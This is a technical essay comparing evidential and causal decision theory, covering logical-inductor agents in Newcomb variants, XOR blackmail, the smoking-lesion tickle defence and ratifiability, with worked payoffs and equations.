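Consider a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor knows no more about the agent than the agent does. She looks up $p_n$, the price of "the agent one-boxes today", in the agent's own inductor and fills the opaque box with that probability. Averaged over her draw, the agent's utility is

$$U_n = 10\,p_n - \mathbf{1}[\text{the agent one-boxes}],$$

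where the last term is 1 if the agent one-boxes and 0 if it two-boxes. (Every payoff is 1 lower than in the original table, which affects no comparison.) The agent would do best on any one day if the inductor expected it to one-box and it then took both boxes. It cannot fool an inductor like this regularly, however, so it can keep $p_n$ high only by one-boxing on most days. This looks like a good reason to one-box.

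But from some day onwards, LIEDT two-boxes whenever it is not exploring. For any small margin, let $\eta_n$ be the probability the inductor assigns to $p_n$ being further than that margin from its true value. The proof starts from the introspection theorem, which implies that $\eta_n$ tends to zero.

Conditioning on an action could in principle disturb this knowledge. However, it can raise the probability of an event by at most a factor of one over the probability of the action. Exploration keeps each action's probability at about $\varepsilon/2$ or more, so with $\varepsilon = 0.02$ the doubt about $p_n$ grows to at most about $100\,\eta_n$, which still tends to zero. The inductor therefore remains nearly certain of $p_n$ given either action, and

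$$\mathbb{E}_n(U_n \mid \text{one-box}) \approx 10\,p_n - 1, \qquad \mathbb{E}_n(U_n \mid \text{two-box}) \approx 10\,p_n.$$

The errors in these two estimates shrink towards zero, but the gap between them stays at 1. Once the errors are small enough, two-boxing has the higher score on every later day.

The same proof works for LICDT. The event that the agent explores and takes a given action also has probability about $\varepsilon/2$, so conditioning on it preserves what the inductor has learned about $p_n$.

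LIEDT already knows its action probability, which is the number the predictor used, so it learns nothing more about the prediction from its choice. The action probability screens off the prediction from the action, meaning that neither is evidence about the other once the probability is known.

| Usual action | $p_n$ | One-boxing pays | Two-boxing pays | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxing | 0.99 | 8.9 | 9.9 | 8.91 |
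| Two-boxing | 0.01 | −0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |

These figures assume $\varepsilon = 0.02$. An agent that started in the first row would switch to two-boxing, because on the days it explored by two-boxing, it would find that this pays 1 more than one-boxing. Its price for one-boxing would then fall, lowering both payoffs, but two-boxing would still pay 1 more. The agent ends up averaging 0.09 a day, while a program that always one-boxes gets 9. Neither agent compares long-run habits when it scores its actions, so neither has a reason to go back.

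A variant of the 5-and-10 problem has the same outcome. The agent receives the value of the note it takes, plus 100 times the probability its inductor assigned to it taking the 5. With the same rate of exploration, the agent would earn about 104 a day if it habitually took the 5, but LIEDT settles into taking the 10 and earns about 11.

### A predictor that knows the action

Now let the predictor know the action itself, so that the opaque box is full exactly when the agent one-boxes. The utility becomes

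$$U_n = 10 \cdot \mathbf{1}[\text{one-box}] - \mathbf{1}[\text{one-box}] = 9 \cdot \mathbf{1}[\text{one-box}].$$

One-boxing scores 9 and two-boxing scores 0, whether or not the agent conditions on exploring. Both agents therefore one-box on every late day except when they explore.

LIEDT one-boxes, as EDT ordinarily does. LICDT also one-boxes, which is surprising because CDT two-boxes when the prediction is not an effect of the action. But this predictor also foresees the exploration steps, so the agent's experiments are not randomised with respect to her prediction. The box is full whenever the agent explores by one-boxing and empty whenever it explores by two-boxing. An experimenter with only these data would conclude that one-boxing fills the box, and LICDT in effect concludes the same about anyone who can foresee its experiments.

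The difference between the two versions depends on whether the prediction is still correlated with the action once the agent's own probabilities are known, not on the predictor's accuracy. Once the agents have settled on two-boxing, the predictor who uses their own inductor is right about 98% of the time (0.99 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01), and they still take both boxes. But both agents would one-box if the predictor were right only 60% of the time and equally accurate on exploration days, because one-boxing would be worth 10 × 0.6 − 1 = 5 and two-boxing 10 × 0.4 = 4.

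### XOR Blackmail

In XOR Blackmail, a disaster may be about to strike the agent. A blackmailer knows whether it will, and can also predict what the agent will do. The blackmailer sends a letter asking for money if and only if either the disaster happens or the agent pays on receiving the letter, but not both (this is what "XOR" means). The letter explains all this truthfully. Yudkowsky and Soares use the problem to argue against EDT. In their view, an evidential agent pays, even if it knows itself well, whereas a causal agent refuses because it sees that paying cannot prevent the disaster.

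Let the disaster have probability 0.01 and cost 2, and let the payment be 1. Suppose that the disaster is pseudorandom, so that the inductor cannot predict it any better than by giving it probability 0.01. The agent's utility is

$$U_n = -2 \cdot \mathbf{1}[\text{disaster}] - \mathbf{1}[\text{the agent pays}].$$

Here LICDT converges to paying when it receives a letter, on days when it is not exploring. The proof uses the days when it receives a letter and does explore. The letter arrives only if there is a disaster or the agent pays, but not both. So if the agent explores by paying, there is no disaster and its utility is −1. If it explores by refusing, there is a disaster and its utility is −2. The inductor learns both facts because they follow from the rule for sending letters, so LICDT's scores approach −1 for paying and −2 for refusing.

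The argument also holds without the exploration clause, because a letter together with a payment implies that there is no disaster, however the agent came to pay. LIEDT therefore has the same scores and also pays.

Paying is a poor policy. An agent that always pays gets a letter on the 99% of days without a disaster and suffers the disaster on the other 1%, so it averages −0.99 − 0.02 = −1.01 a day. An agent that always refuses gets a letter only when the disaster strikes, and averages −0.02 a day. The disaster is equally common for both. David Lewis accused EDT of "managing the news", and the payer does this literally by spending 1 to be in a situation where the news is good. An evidential agent that heard of the scheme in advance would rather block the blackmailer's letters than pay when they arrive.

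Both agents refuse to pay if the blackmailer can predict them only by consulting their own inductor. Suppose she cannot foresee the agent's action and instead makes a random forecast, predicting "pays" with the probability $q$ that the inductor assigns to paying after a letter. Given $q$ and the letter, the action is then no evidence about the disaster. Paying costs 1 and improves nothing, so the agents pay only when they explore, and $q$ falls to about 0.01. A letter now arrives with probability 0.01 × 0.99 because of a disaster and with probability 0.99 × 0.01 because of a false forecast of "pays". These probabilities are equal, so a letter means an even chance of disaster. On average, refusing then scores −1 and paying scores −2.

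### Refusing for a bad reason

The theorem about LICDT covers only the days on which the agent does not explore, and exploration can prevent most of the payments. This happens when the agent explores by taking any action whose probability has fallen below a floor. With two options and a floor of 0.02, the agent refuses to pay whenever it is more than 98% sure that it will pay.

Let the disaster have probability 0.0001, much lower than the floor. Suppose the agent paid a letter on at least 2% of days. It would refuse letters only on days with a disaster, which are at most 0.01% of days, so it would pay at least 99.5% of its letters. The inductor would learn this, and whenever a letter came it would be more than 98% sure that the agent would pay. But the floor would then make the agent refuse. The blackmailer would foresee the refusal and send no letter unless there was a disaster. The agent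 therefore cannot be paying letters on at least 2% of days.

To find out how often it does pay, let $r$ be the share of days on which the agent would pay if it got a letter, $d$ the probability of the disaster and $\varepsilon$ the floor. The agent pays a letter on a share $r(1-d)$ of days and refuses one on a share $(1-r)d$. Its belief settles where the proportion of letters it pays is exactly at the ceiling:

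$$\frac{r(1-d)}{r(1-d) + (1-r)d} = 1 - \varepsilon.$$

With $d = 0.0001$ and $\varepsilon = 0.02$, the agent would pay on about 0.5% of days and lose about 0.005 a day in total. An agent that always paid would lose about 1 a day. The benefit depends on the disaster being rare. With the original probability of 0.01, the agent would pay on about a third of days and lose about 0.35 a day.

So the agent does well when disasters are rare enough, but it refuses because it is almost sure that it is about to pay, which is an absurd reason. This belief is well calibrated on the days when letters arrive. On nearly all other days, the blackmailer works out that the agent would refuse if it got a letter, and so doesn't send one.

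The same mechanism does harm in the transparent Newcomb problem, where the agent can see into both boxes. The predictor fills the large box if and only if she predicts that the agent will take only that box on seeing it full. Yudkowsky and Soares endorse one-boxing even when the agent can see the money. They point out that if the predictor is right 99% of the time, an agent inclined to take both boxes will find the large one empty in 99 cases out of 100.

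Suppose the predictor is perfect and the agent uses a floor of 0.02. The agent then sees a full box only on days when it will one-box. If it saw a full box infinitely often, its probability of one-boxing after seeing one would approach 1. But once that probability passed 0.98, the floor would make the agent take both boxes, so the predictor would leave the large box empty. The agent therefore sees a full box only finitely many times, even if it would otherwise prefer to one-box. After that, the large box is empty every day and the agent gets at most 1, while a reliable one-boxer gets 10.

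This is the equation above with $d = 0$, and its only solution is $r = 0$. In XOR Blackmail, an occasional disaster brings a letter that the agent refuses, which lowers its belief back below the ceiling. Transparent Newcomb has no such disaster, so the agent never two-boxes after seeing a full box, and its belief never falls. Other methods of exploration do only slightly better against perfect predictors.

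### When the two agents agree

LIEDT and LICDT gave the same answer in every problem so far, but they can differ when the environment treats exploration differently from deliberate choice. Suppose action 1 pays 10 if the agent takes it while exploring and 0 otherwise, while action 2 always pays 5. With $\varepsilon = 0.02$, LICDT evaluates actions using only exploration days, so it values action 1 at 10 and takes it whenever it can. It earns only about 0.15 a day because nearly all of its deliberate choices pay nothing.

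LIEDT scores action 1 by its average payoff over all the days on which the agent takes it. If the agent takes action 1 only while exploring, on 1% of days, the score is 10, so the agent takes it more often. If it takes action 1 on more than 2% of days, fewer than half of those days are exploration days, so the score is below 5 and the agent prefers action 2. The agent therefore settles at taking action 1 on 2% of days and earns about 5 a day.

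An environment like this pays for the agent's reasons as well as its actions, and one could design it to punish whichever theory one dislikes. To compare the agents on equal terms, it helps to set such problems aside. Let a decision problem be a rule $U_n(A_n)$ that gives the payoff for each agent and each day. The following definitions narrow the class step by step:

- A problem is **fair** if any two agents with the same limiting action probabilities also have the same limiting expected utility for each action, and if these limits do not change when one also conditions on exploring.
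- A fair problem is **continuous** if the limiting expected utilities vary continuously with the limiting action probabilities.
- A problem is **deterministically fair** if the payoff on day $n$ depends only on the action the agent takes and on the probabilities that its own inductor gives to its actions that day.

Written out, the first definition says that if $\lim \mathbb{P}_n(A_n = a) = \lim \mathbb{P}_n(B_n = a)$ for every action $a$, then

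$$\lim \mathbb{E}_n(U_n(A_n) \mid A_n = a) = \lim \mathbb{E}_n(U_n(B_n) \mid B_n = a) = \lim \mathbb{E}_n(U_n(A_n) \mid A_n = a \wedge S_n).$$

The example with a bonus for exploring is unfair. Both versions of Newcomb's problem above are deterministically fair, as is the problem of the thief and the mind-reading guard. XOR Blackmail is not deterministically fair, because its payoff also depends on the disaster. This definition of fairness is provisional. Its drawback is that it uses the inductor itself to measure action probabilities, so whether a problem counts as fair may depend on the choice of inductor.

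A continuous fair problem always has an equilibrium, for the same reasons that games do. An equilibrium is a set of action probabilities that, apart from exploration, favours only actions that are best given those same probabilities. If either agent's action probabilities converge, they converge to an equilibrium. If they converged to anything else, some action would keep more than its exploration share despite having a lower limiting expected utility than another action. But from some day on, the agent would also score that action lower than the other, so it would take it only when exploring. Fairness gives both agents the same limiting expected utilities, so they have the same equilibria.

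LIEDT and LICDT may still behave differently. In a problem with several equilibria, such as the earlier one with payoffs $3p$ and $1 - p$, LIEDT could converge to one equilibrium and LICDT to another, or one of the agents might not converge.

The two agents provably converge to the same behaviour in a much simpler class of problems, where utility depends only on the action, each action has the same utility every day and for every agent, and no two actions have equal utility. Exploration makes both agents try every action often enough for the inductor to learn its utility to any desired precision. Once the errors are less than half the gap between the best action and the second best, both agents score the best action highest. With $k$ actions, each agent then takes the best one with probability $1 - \varepsilon + \varepsilon/k$ and each of the others with probability $\varepsilon/k$. This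 class includes the 5-and-10 problem and Newcomb's problem with a predictor that knows the action.

For continuous deterministically fair problems, it is only conjectured that LICDT converges to a given mixed strategy with some logical inductor if and only if LIEDT converges to that strategy with some logical inductor. Even if true, this would not guarantee that two agents with the same inductor reach the same equilibrium.

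The conjecture is plausible because the two agents score actions almost identically in such problems. As in the Newcomb proof, the inductor knows the day's action probabilities almost exactly, whichever condition the agent uses. When the payoff depends only on these probabilities and the action, both agents' scores for an action approach the same number. The agents can then choose differently only when two actions are nearly tied and small errors in the scores decide between them. But a mixed equilibrium requires such ties, so these errors can't be ignored. Nobody has a good general account of what either agent converges to or how well it does, and a proof would probably need one.

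### Inductors that play one another

The conjecture still appears to be open, but a related result shows one way to make causal and evidential reasoning coincide. *Logical Inductors Converge to Correlated Equilibria (Kinda)* considers agents with logical inductors that play a game against each other every day and explore less and less often. Their long-run behaviour is a correlated equilibrium if, in the limit, no player's own move changes her probabilities for the others' moves. In a correlated equilibrium, the players' moves may be linked, as drivers' moves are by a traffic light, but a player who knows only her own move cannot expect to gain by changing it.

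The proof starts with the days on which a player's prices make some action $a$ worse than another by EDT's standard. *logical inductor lemmas* shows that the days on which the player takes $a$ anyway make up a share of all days that tends to zero. If the price of "the player takes $a$" stayed above, say, 0.1 on infinitely many such days, the inductor's payoff estimates would be accurate, and the player would hardly ever take $a$. Traders could then profit by selling shares in that sentence until its price fell.

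So when a player takes $a$, it is nearly always the best reply by EDT's standard to what she expects of the others. Since her move doesn't shift those expectations, $a$ is also the best reply by CDT's standard. An action that is best against each of several forecasts is also best against their average, and the inductor's forecasts are accurate on average. So $a$ is a best reply to what the others actually do on the days she takes it, which is the condition for a correlated equilibrium.

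The result assumes that the moves are independent, and it fails without that assumption. *Logical Inductors Converge to Correlated Equilibria (Kinda)* gives the example of matching pennies against a much stronger inductor, which can predict the agent's deliberate choices but not its exploration steps. The agent wins if the coins differ, and gets a tiny consolation prize if both show heads. In the ordinary game, it should play heads about half the time. Against this opponent it wins only when it explores, so it learns to play heads almost every day and collect the consolation prize. That is not an equilibrium, because the agent would gain by switching to tails if the opponent's move stayed the same.

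Even where the assumption holds, the action probabilities need not converge. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each would most like to go straight while the other swerves. Suppose a rich trader in the first driver's inductor lowers the estimated value of swerving on even days, and one in the second driver's inductor does the same on odd days. Each driver learns to swerve when the other is likely to go straight. The pattern probably continues after the traders run out of money, because a driver who explores by going straight on a day when it usually swerves crashes. The argument for this is only a sketch, but if it is right, each driver's probability of swerving alternates between nearly 0 and nearly 1 forever, and the definitions of fairness don't apply because they concern limiting probabilities.

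*When EDT=CDT, ADT Does Well* (2018) makes a similar assumption for a different type of agent. Asymptotic decision theory (ADT) takes a set of hypotheses about how the agent's program affects what happens, filters out those that predict badly, and chooses among the rest. When two identical ADT agents play chicken, one false hypothesis passes the filter. It implies that going straight is the better move, so the agents sometimes crash.

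A second filter fixes this by comparing two estimates: the utility if one inserts an action directly into the hypothesis, and the utility if one inserts the whole agent and conditions on its taking that action. It rejects a hypothesis if these differ, unless the agent almost never acts on that hypothesis. In effect, CDT and EDT must agree on the hypotheses the agent uses. If the true hypothesis passes both filters, the agent's average daily shortfall, compared with always acting on the true hypothesis, tends to zero. The proof needs a finite list of hypotheses, and it is hard to guarantee that the true one passes.

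## Ratifiable choices and the tickle defence

LIEDT takes both boxes when the predictor has only the information available to the agent's inductor, because an agent that knows its action probabilities learns nothing about the prediction from its action. In the early 1980s, the philosophers Richard Jeffrey, who developed EDT, and Ellery Eells argued similarly that a person who knows her own beliefs and desires learns nothing more about the world from her choice, so EDT recommends the same choice as CDT.

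### The smoking lesion

In the standard example, smoking does not cause cancer, but half of all people have a lesion that always causes cancer and also inclines them to smoke. People with the lesion smoke with probability 0.9 and everyone else with probability 0.1. Cancer has a utility of -10 and smoking has a utility of 1.

Nine smokers in ten have the lesion, and so does one non-smoker in ten. Under EDT, smoking therefore scores 1 − 9 = −8 and abstaining −1, so EDT favours abstaining. Under CDT, the chance of having the lesion is 0.5 either way, so smoking scores −4 and abstaining −5. Most people find CDT's answer more sensible. One-boxers in Newcomb's problem can say that they leave with more money, but people who followed EDT and abstained would get cancer as often as before and miss the pleasure of smoking.

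The tickle defence of EDT starts from the fact that the lesion must influence behaviour somehow. Suppose it produces a craving (the "tickle"). A woman who feels the craving knows that her tendency to smoke is 0.9, so she knows she has the lesion. For her, smoking scores −9 and abstaining −10. A woman without the craving knows she does not have the lesion, so smoking scores 1 and abstaining 0. Both should smoke, as CDT advises, because the craving screens off the lesion from the act. Vassend's *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing* (2022) describes a version with a gene in place of the lesion. There the craving lies on the causal path from the gene to smoking, and conditioning on the craving removes the correlation between smoking and cancer, just as conditioning on the gene would.

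People don't always feel a craving, so Eells proposed a "metatickle", which is a fact about the agent's own beliefs and desires. He assumed that a common cause can make a rational person choose an act only by giving her beliefs and desires that make it look best. If she knows these beliefs and desires, the act gives her no further evidence about the cause. Jeffrey's version concerns the beliefs and desires an agent has at the end of deliberation, since these are the ones she acts on.

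David Lewis accepted that this argument keeps a fully rational agent out of Newcomb problems, but objected that decision theory should also advise partly rational people, who may not know before they act how strong their desires are. Huttegger, in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* (2023), replies that CDT is demanding too, because it requires an agent to identify and weigh every relevant causal relationship. He thinks one should compare the best version of each theory and treat whether people can follow them as a separate question.

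### Robots that cannot observe their own preferences

If the tickle defence is right, everyone in a population that follows EDT smokes, whether or not they feel the craving, so the probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 are wrong. They are also wrong if everyone follows the first calculation, which favoured abstaining, and smokes only on rare exploration steps. Smokers would then be no more likely than others to have the lesion, so EDT would score smoking at −4 and abstaining at −5, and favour smoking. Abram Demski concludes in *Smoking Lesion Steelman* that the problem is ill-posed, because the correlation it assumes cannot hold among agents who follow EDT.

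The correlation cannot hold among agents who follow CDT either, since they all smoke. If the lesion sometimes overrides a person's decision, she is not really choosing whether to smoke. How much this matters depends on what a decision theory is for. An adviser can tell a confused person what to do given her beliefs, even if those beliefs don't fit someone who takes the advice. A programmer who wants to test a decision procedure must be able to run it in the problem, and the statistics it receives should match what it then does.

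Demski repairs the problem by using robots that do not know their own preferences. Each robot has one module that holds its beliefs and another that holds its utility function and chooses its actions. The first module cannot observe the second, so a robot can learn what it likes only from what it does. Some robots love smoking, and the others slightly dislike it because of the expense. A hunter has a list of the smoke-lovers' serial numbers and destroys every robot on the list, whether or not it smokes.

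| | Destroyed | Not destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke-lover smokes | −90 | 10 |
| Smoke-lover abstains | −100 | 0 |
| Other robot smokes | −101 | −1 |
| Other robot abstains | −100 | 0 |

Suppose the two types are equally common, and the robots follow EDT and explore by smoking at a small rate $\varepsilon$. If all of them smoked only when exploring, smoking would not be evidence of a robot's type. A smoke-lover would expect −40 from smoking and −50 from abstaining, so it would smoke. But if all smoke-lovers smoked, a robot that smoked would almost certainly be destroyed and one that abstained would be very unlikely to be, so smoke-lovers would abstain. They therefore settle at an intermediate rate of smoking, where smoking and abstaining have the same expected utility.

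A commenter worked out this rate. Let $n$ be the share of smoke-lovers, and let them smoke at $k$ times the exploration rate. Smoking is worth 10 to them and destruction costs 100, so they are indifferent when smoking raises the probability of destruction by 0.1. When $\varepsilon$ is small, a robot that abstains has a probability of about $n$ of being a smoke-lover, so the condition is

$$\frac{kn}{kn + 1 - n} = n + \frac{1}{10}, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad k = 1 + \frac{1}{9n - 10n^2}.$$

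With equal numbers of each type, $k$ is 1.5. A robot that smokes then has a 60% chance of being destroyed and one that abstains has a 50% chance, so a smoke-lover expects −50 either way. $k$ is 2.25 when smoke-lovers make up 10% or 80% of the robots, and it grows without limit as their share approaches 90%. Above 90%, smoking cannot raise the probability of destruction by 0.1 when smoking is this rare, because that probability would exceed 1. The smoke-lovers then smoke with probability $10 - 9/n$, or about 53% of the time if they make up 95% of the robots. The commenter's simulation gave the same results.

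With equal numbers, the smoke-lovers almost never smoke, and the hunter destroys them all anyway. Smoke-lovers that followed CDT would always smoke and get −90 instead of about −100. Demski says that choosing a policy in advance would not help EDT here, because a robot has no useful earlier point at which it knows less.

Demski suggests that CDT and EDT would agree for an ideal agent that could condition on everything that influences its decision. An agent that cannot do this may mistake a correlation for a reason to act, and CDT corrects the mistake by removing the correlations that this knowledge would have screened off. He admits that these robots are badly designed and that he has no example with a better design. A robot that knew its action probabilities would avoid the problem. With $\varepsilon$ at 2%, a smoke-lover would smoke 3% of the time and any other robot 2%. A robot that knew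 it smoked 3% of the time would know that it was a smoke-lover, and would smoke.

### The same ignorance turned against CDT

Another commenter constructed a case against CDT with the same kind of robots. In this version the robots don't mind being destroyed. A smoke-lover enjoys smoking but becomes terribly ill afterwards unless the hunter destroys it first, so smoking is worth 10 to it if it is destroyed and −90 if not. Smoking is worth −100 to any other robot, and abstaining is worth 0 to every robot.

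No other robot would choose to smoke, so under EDT a smoke-lover treats smoking as near proof that it is a smoke-lover and will be destroyed. Smoking therefore scores about 10, and the robot smokes. This is the better choice, since the hunter will destroy it. Under CDT, the smoke-lover keeps its prior of 0.5 that it is a smoke-lover, so smoking scores 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−90) = −40, and it abstains.

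One reply defends CDT with a story that has almost the same payoffs. A magic sword helps good people do heroic deeds and gives evil people a lifelong itch, but people don't know which kind they are. Someone who thinks she is quite likely to be evil seems right to leave the sword alone, even if she is good. If she felt a warm glow at the thought of using it well, she might infer that she is good, but the problem assumes she has no such evidence. On this view, the EDT robot relies on evidence it isn't supposed to have when it conditions on its action.

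The commenter who proposed the reversed case argues that both cases arise from an inconsistency in how the robots calculate. A smoke-lover considers the possibility that it belongs to the other type but still values the outcome as a smoke-lover would. If it instead evaluated each possibility with the utility function of the type it would then be, its action would reveal nothing about its preferences and no Newcomblike problem would arise. If this diagnosis is right, neither case is strong evidence against either theory, because both cases depend on a defect that an agent following either theory could have.

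Demski's own reply looks for a rule that handles both cases. It scores an action by its gain over the alternative:

$$\text{Gain}(a) = E(U \mid a) - E(U \mid a,\, do(\bar a)),$$

where $\bar a$ is the other action. The agent first conditions on $a$ to learn about itself, and then compares $a$ with an intervention that replaces it. In the original robot problem, suppose smoke-lovers smoke and the others do not. For a smoke-lover, smoking then gains 10, since the hunter destroys it either way. Abstaining gains −10, since a robot that abstains expects to survive and could have enjoyed smoking. The smoke-lover therefore smokes. Demski says that it also smokes in the reversed case, with gains of 10 and 0. But on his formula, abstaining there gains 90, because a robot that abstains expects to survive, and smoking would then cost it 90. So the rule favours abstaining, as CDT does. Demski himself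 calls the rule ad hoc.

### An inference that conditioning cannot capture

The robots lack information about themselves, but Vassend argues that EDT has a problem even when an agent has all the relevant information. He describes the tickle defence as one of several ways that sophisticated versions of EDT imitate CDT by conditioning on confounders, which are common causes of the act and the outcome. He then considers cases unrelated to Newcomb's problem in which the best act does not influence the outcome the agent wants, and claims that such cases are impossible under EDT.

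The reason lies in the laws of probability. Suppose a patient recovers with probability 0.5 if a doctor does nothing and with probability 0.3 if he gives either of two drugs. It is natural to say that doing nothing has no influence on recovery, and that it is best because the drugs are harmful. In EDT, an act makes no difference to recovery if conditioning on it leaves the probability of recovery unchanged. But the unconditional probability is an average over everything the doctor might do:

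$$P(\text{recovery}) = 0.5\,P(\text{nothing}) + 0.3\,P(\text{drug}).$$

This is below 0.5 unless the doctor is certain to do nothing, so under EDT doing nothing appears to promote recovery. An act that leaves the probability unchanged cannot be better than all the others, because an average is below its highest term whenever a lower term has any weight. Conditioning on a confounder does not help, since the same averaging applies for each of its values.

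EDT still advises the doctor to do nothing, so this objection concerns his reasons, not his choice. Vassend argues that a complete theory of rational action should explain why an act is best, and that people who lack precise probabilities often decide by this kind of reasoning. Self-knowledge reduces the difference that doing nothing seems to make, but doesn't eliminate it. If the doctor gives each act a probability of one third, the probability of recovery is about 0.37. If he knows that he will do nothing 99% of the time, it is 0.498, so doing nothing hardly seems to matter.

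### Ratifiable choices

The tickle defence relies on what an agent knows about herself before she chooses. In 1983 Jeffrey proposed a test that uses what she learns by choosing. A choice is ratifiable if it still looks best once the agent knows it is the choice she will make. Harper, in *Mixed Strategies and Ratifiability in Causal Decision Theory* (1986), puts this into a formula. Let $B_1, B_2, \dots$ be the possible states of the world, such as the box being full or empty. The value of an act $A'$ to someone who has settled on $A$ is

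$$U_A(A') = \sum_i P(B_i \mid A)\,U(A', B_i),$$

and $A$ is ratifiable if $U_A(A) \ge U_A(A')$ for every alternative $A'$. Settling on $A$ can change what the agent believes about the states, but she then holds the states fixed while she compares the acts.

In Newcomb's problem with a 99% accurate predictor, an agent who has settled on one-boxing believes that the opaque box is full with probability 0.99. One-boxing then scores 9.9 and two-boxing 10.9, so one-boxing is not ratifiable. For an agent who has settled on two-boxing, two-boxing scores 1.1 and one-boxing 0.1, so two-boxing is ratifiable. Jeffrey introduced the ratifiability test to make EDT agree with CDT in cases like this. Brian Skyrms later argued that, on a reasonable interpretation, the ratifiable acts are the ones CDT would choose if the agent first updated on which act she was going to select.

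Harper illustrates the test with a game in which you are certain that your opponent will make her best reply to whatever you do. Your payoff comes first in each cell:

| | Opponent plays 1 | Opponent plays 2 |
|---|---|---|
| You play 1 | 3, 10 | 0, 1 |
| You play 2 | 10, 1 | 2, 10 |

Under EDT, your first move scores 3 and your second scores 2, so you should play the first. But the second move gives you more whatever the opponent does. If you settle on the first move, you expect her to play move 1, and your second move would then give you 10 instead of 3. Only the second move is ratifiable, and it is your part of the game's equilibrium.

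Some problems have no ratifiable act. One is the story of the traveller whom Death awaits in the city where it expects to find him. In another, devised by Reed Richter, you and a partner each choose one of two options. You both get 10 if you both choose the first, −1,000 if you both choose the second, and 100 if you choose differently. You expect your partner to choose as you do, although neither choice affects the other. Neither option is ratifiable, because whichever you settle on, you expect your partner to choose it too, and switching would bring you 100. Richter thought the first option was plainly right, since it avoids the heavy loss, and took this as a point in favour of EDT.

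Harper's answer is to allow mixed strategies. Suppose your partner uses the same probability $x$ for the first option as you do, but makes a separate draw. The two options are then equally good when

$$10x + 100(1-x) = 100x - 1000(1-x), \quad \text{so} \quad x = \tfrac{110}{119} \approx 0.924.$$

At this value, each player expects about 16.8, more than the 10 that both get from the first option. No other shared probability does better, so the ratifiable mixture is also the best policy for the pair.

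Ratifiability can lead to absurd choices if mixed strategies aren't allowed. In a shell game devised by Skyrms, a predictor who expects you to take shell 1 puts 10 cents under it and nothing under the others. If she expects you to take shell 2, she puts \$10 under it and \$100 under shell 3. If she expects you to take shell 3, she puts \$20 under it and \$200 under shell 2. Shell 1 is the only single shell that is ratifiable, and it yields 10 cents. Taking shell 2 with probability 2/3 and shell 3 with probability 1/3 is also ratifiable, and it yields about \$73 on average.

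Harper recommends choosing the ratifiable option, pure or mixed, that has the highest expected utility under CDT. Like the thief program, the agent does not need dice to carry out a mixture. Her own reasoning serves as the chance device if it makes her less inclined towards an act whenever that inclination grows too strong.

### A settled belief in place of a chosen mixture

Plommer's *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions* (2015) describes a game that shows what mixed strategies require. A host foresaw which of two boxes, A or B, the contestant would open, and hid \$100 in the other. She gets an extra \$10 for opening A. If she expects to open A with probability $p$, then under CDT opening A is worth $100(1-p) + 10$ and opening B is worth $100p$. These are equal at $p = 0.55$, where each box is worth \$55.

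Suppose the host can foresee only the probability $p$ that she will open A. If $p$ is exactly 0.55, he hides the money at random, putting it in A with probability 0.45. Opening A with probability 0.55 is then ratifiable, because every alternative is also worth \$55. If he can instead foresee which box she will actually open, she never finds the \$100 and expects only 0.55 × \$10 = \$5.50 from the mixture. CDT still holds the location of the money fixed, so opening either box for certain seems to be worth \$55. She would prefer either to the mixture, so the mixture is not ratifiable.

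Plommer compares the mistake to a bet on two brothers from an animal shelter, Tom and Tim, who are either both cats or both dogs. You must bet that Tim is a dog if Tom is a cat, and that Tim is a cat if Tom is a dog. Each bet on Tim would be fair on its own, but you always lose, because the fact that decides which bet you make also decides who wins. A mixture over acts $A_1$ and $A_2$ works in the same way when the predictor can foresee the act. If $M$ is the mixture that gives $A_1$ probability $p$, then

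$$U_M(M) = p\,U_{A_1}(A_1) + (1-p)\,U_{A_2}(A_2),$$
$$U_M(A_1) = p\,U_{A_1}(A_1) + (1-p)\,U_{A_2}(A_1).$$

If $A_2$ is not ratifiable because $A_1$ looks better to someone who has settled on $A_2$, the second line is larger than the first. The agent then prefers $A_1$ to the mixture. If neither act is ratifiable, no mixture of them is ratifiable either.

This objection applies to Frank Arntzenius's theory of mixed decisions and to a similar proposal by David Wallace. Harper avoids it by assuming that the predictor cannot foresee the outcome of the agent's chance device. Similarly, the objection does not apply to the thief's resting point, because the guard reads only the thief's probability.

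James Joyce's view depends less on mixtures. He in effect treats the decision as the agent's settled belief about what she will do, which she reaches before she acts. Suppose the contestant in the two-box game gives a probability of 0.5 to opening each box. Opening A is then worth \$60 and opening B \$50, so she gives a probability of 0.5 to opening the worse box while believing that she maximises expected utility. These beliefs are inconsistent, and only $p = 0.55$ removes the inconsistency. Joyce therefore thinks that CDT requires her to reach that belief before she acts, since she can get the information without losing anything. Once she has it, she may open either box.

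Plommer tentatively accepts this account of the agent's beliefs but rejects Joyce's further claim that she may also choose a mixture. He denies that rationality requires ratifiable choices, since such cases have none. A difficulty remains if the contestant picks a box and comes to expect that she will open it, because her beliefs are then no longer settled and she will want the other one. The thief program never reaches this stage, because it acts before it can predict its own action.

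### How deliberation settles

Skyrms modelled deliberation as a gradual change in an agent's probability for each act. In the simplest model, her probability for an act rises while that act looks better than the alternative. Under CDT, deliberation about Newcomb's problem leads to two-boxing, because two-boxing always scores 1 more than one-boxing.

An EDT agent's choice depends on how strongly her act is correlated with the prediction. Let $x$ be her probability of two-boxing, and let $g$ be her probability that the opaque box is full given one-boxing minus her probability that it is full given two-boxing. If the full box is worth 10 and the other box is worth 1, one-boxing scores higher whenever $g$ is above 0.1. If deliberation leaves $g$ unchanged at 0.98, for example, $x$ falls to 0 and she takes one box.

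The tickle defence implies that $g$ should shrink as she learns about herself. Skyrms represented this by letting $g$ go to 0 as $x$ approaches either 0 or 1, on the assumption that an agent who is nearly sure of her act has little left to learn from it. For example, let $g = 4x(1-x)$:

| Probability of two-boxing, $x$ | $g$ | Act with the higher score | $x$ then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.04 | two-boxing | rises |
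| 0.10 | 0.36 | one-boxing | falls |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | one-boxing | falls |
| 0.90 | 0.36 | one-boxing | falls |
| 0.99 | 0.04 | two-boxing | rises |

An agent whose initial probability of taking both boxes is above about 0.974 ends up certain that she will take both. From almost any other starting point, she gets stuck at a probability of about 0.026. She is then nearly sure that she will take one box, but has what Skyrms called "nagging Eellsian doubts". The two acts have equal scores at that point, so EDT allows either, while CDT still rules out one-boxing. Self-knowledge of this kind is therefore not enough to make the two theories agree.

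Eells replied that an agent also feels some urgency to decide, which would push her out of such states. Huttegger objects that this adds a new attitude to EDT instead of defending it, and doubts that urgency alone would lead to two-boxing.

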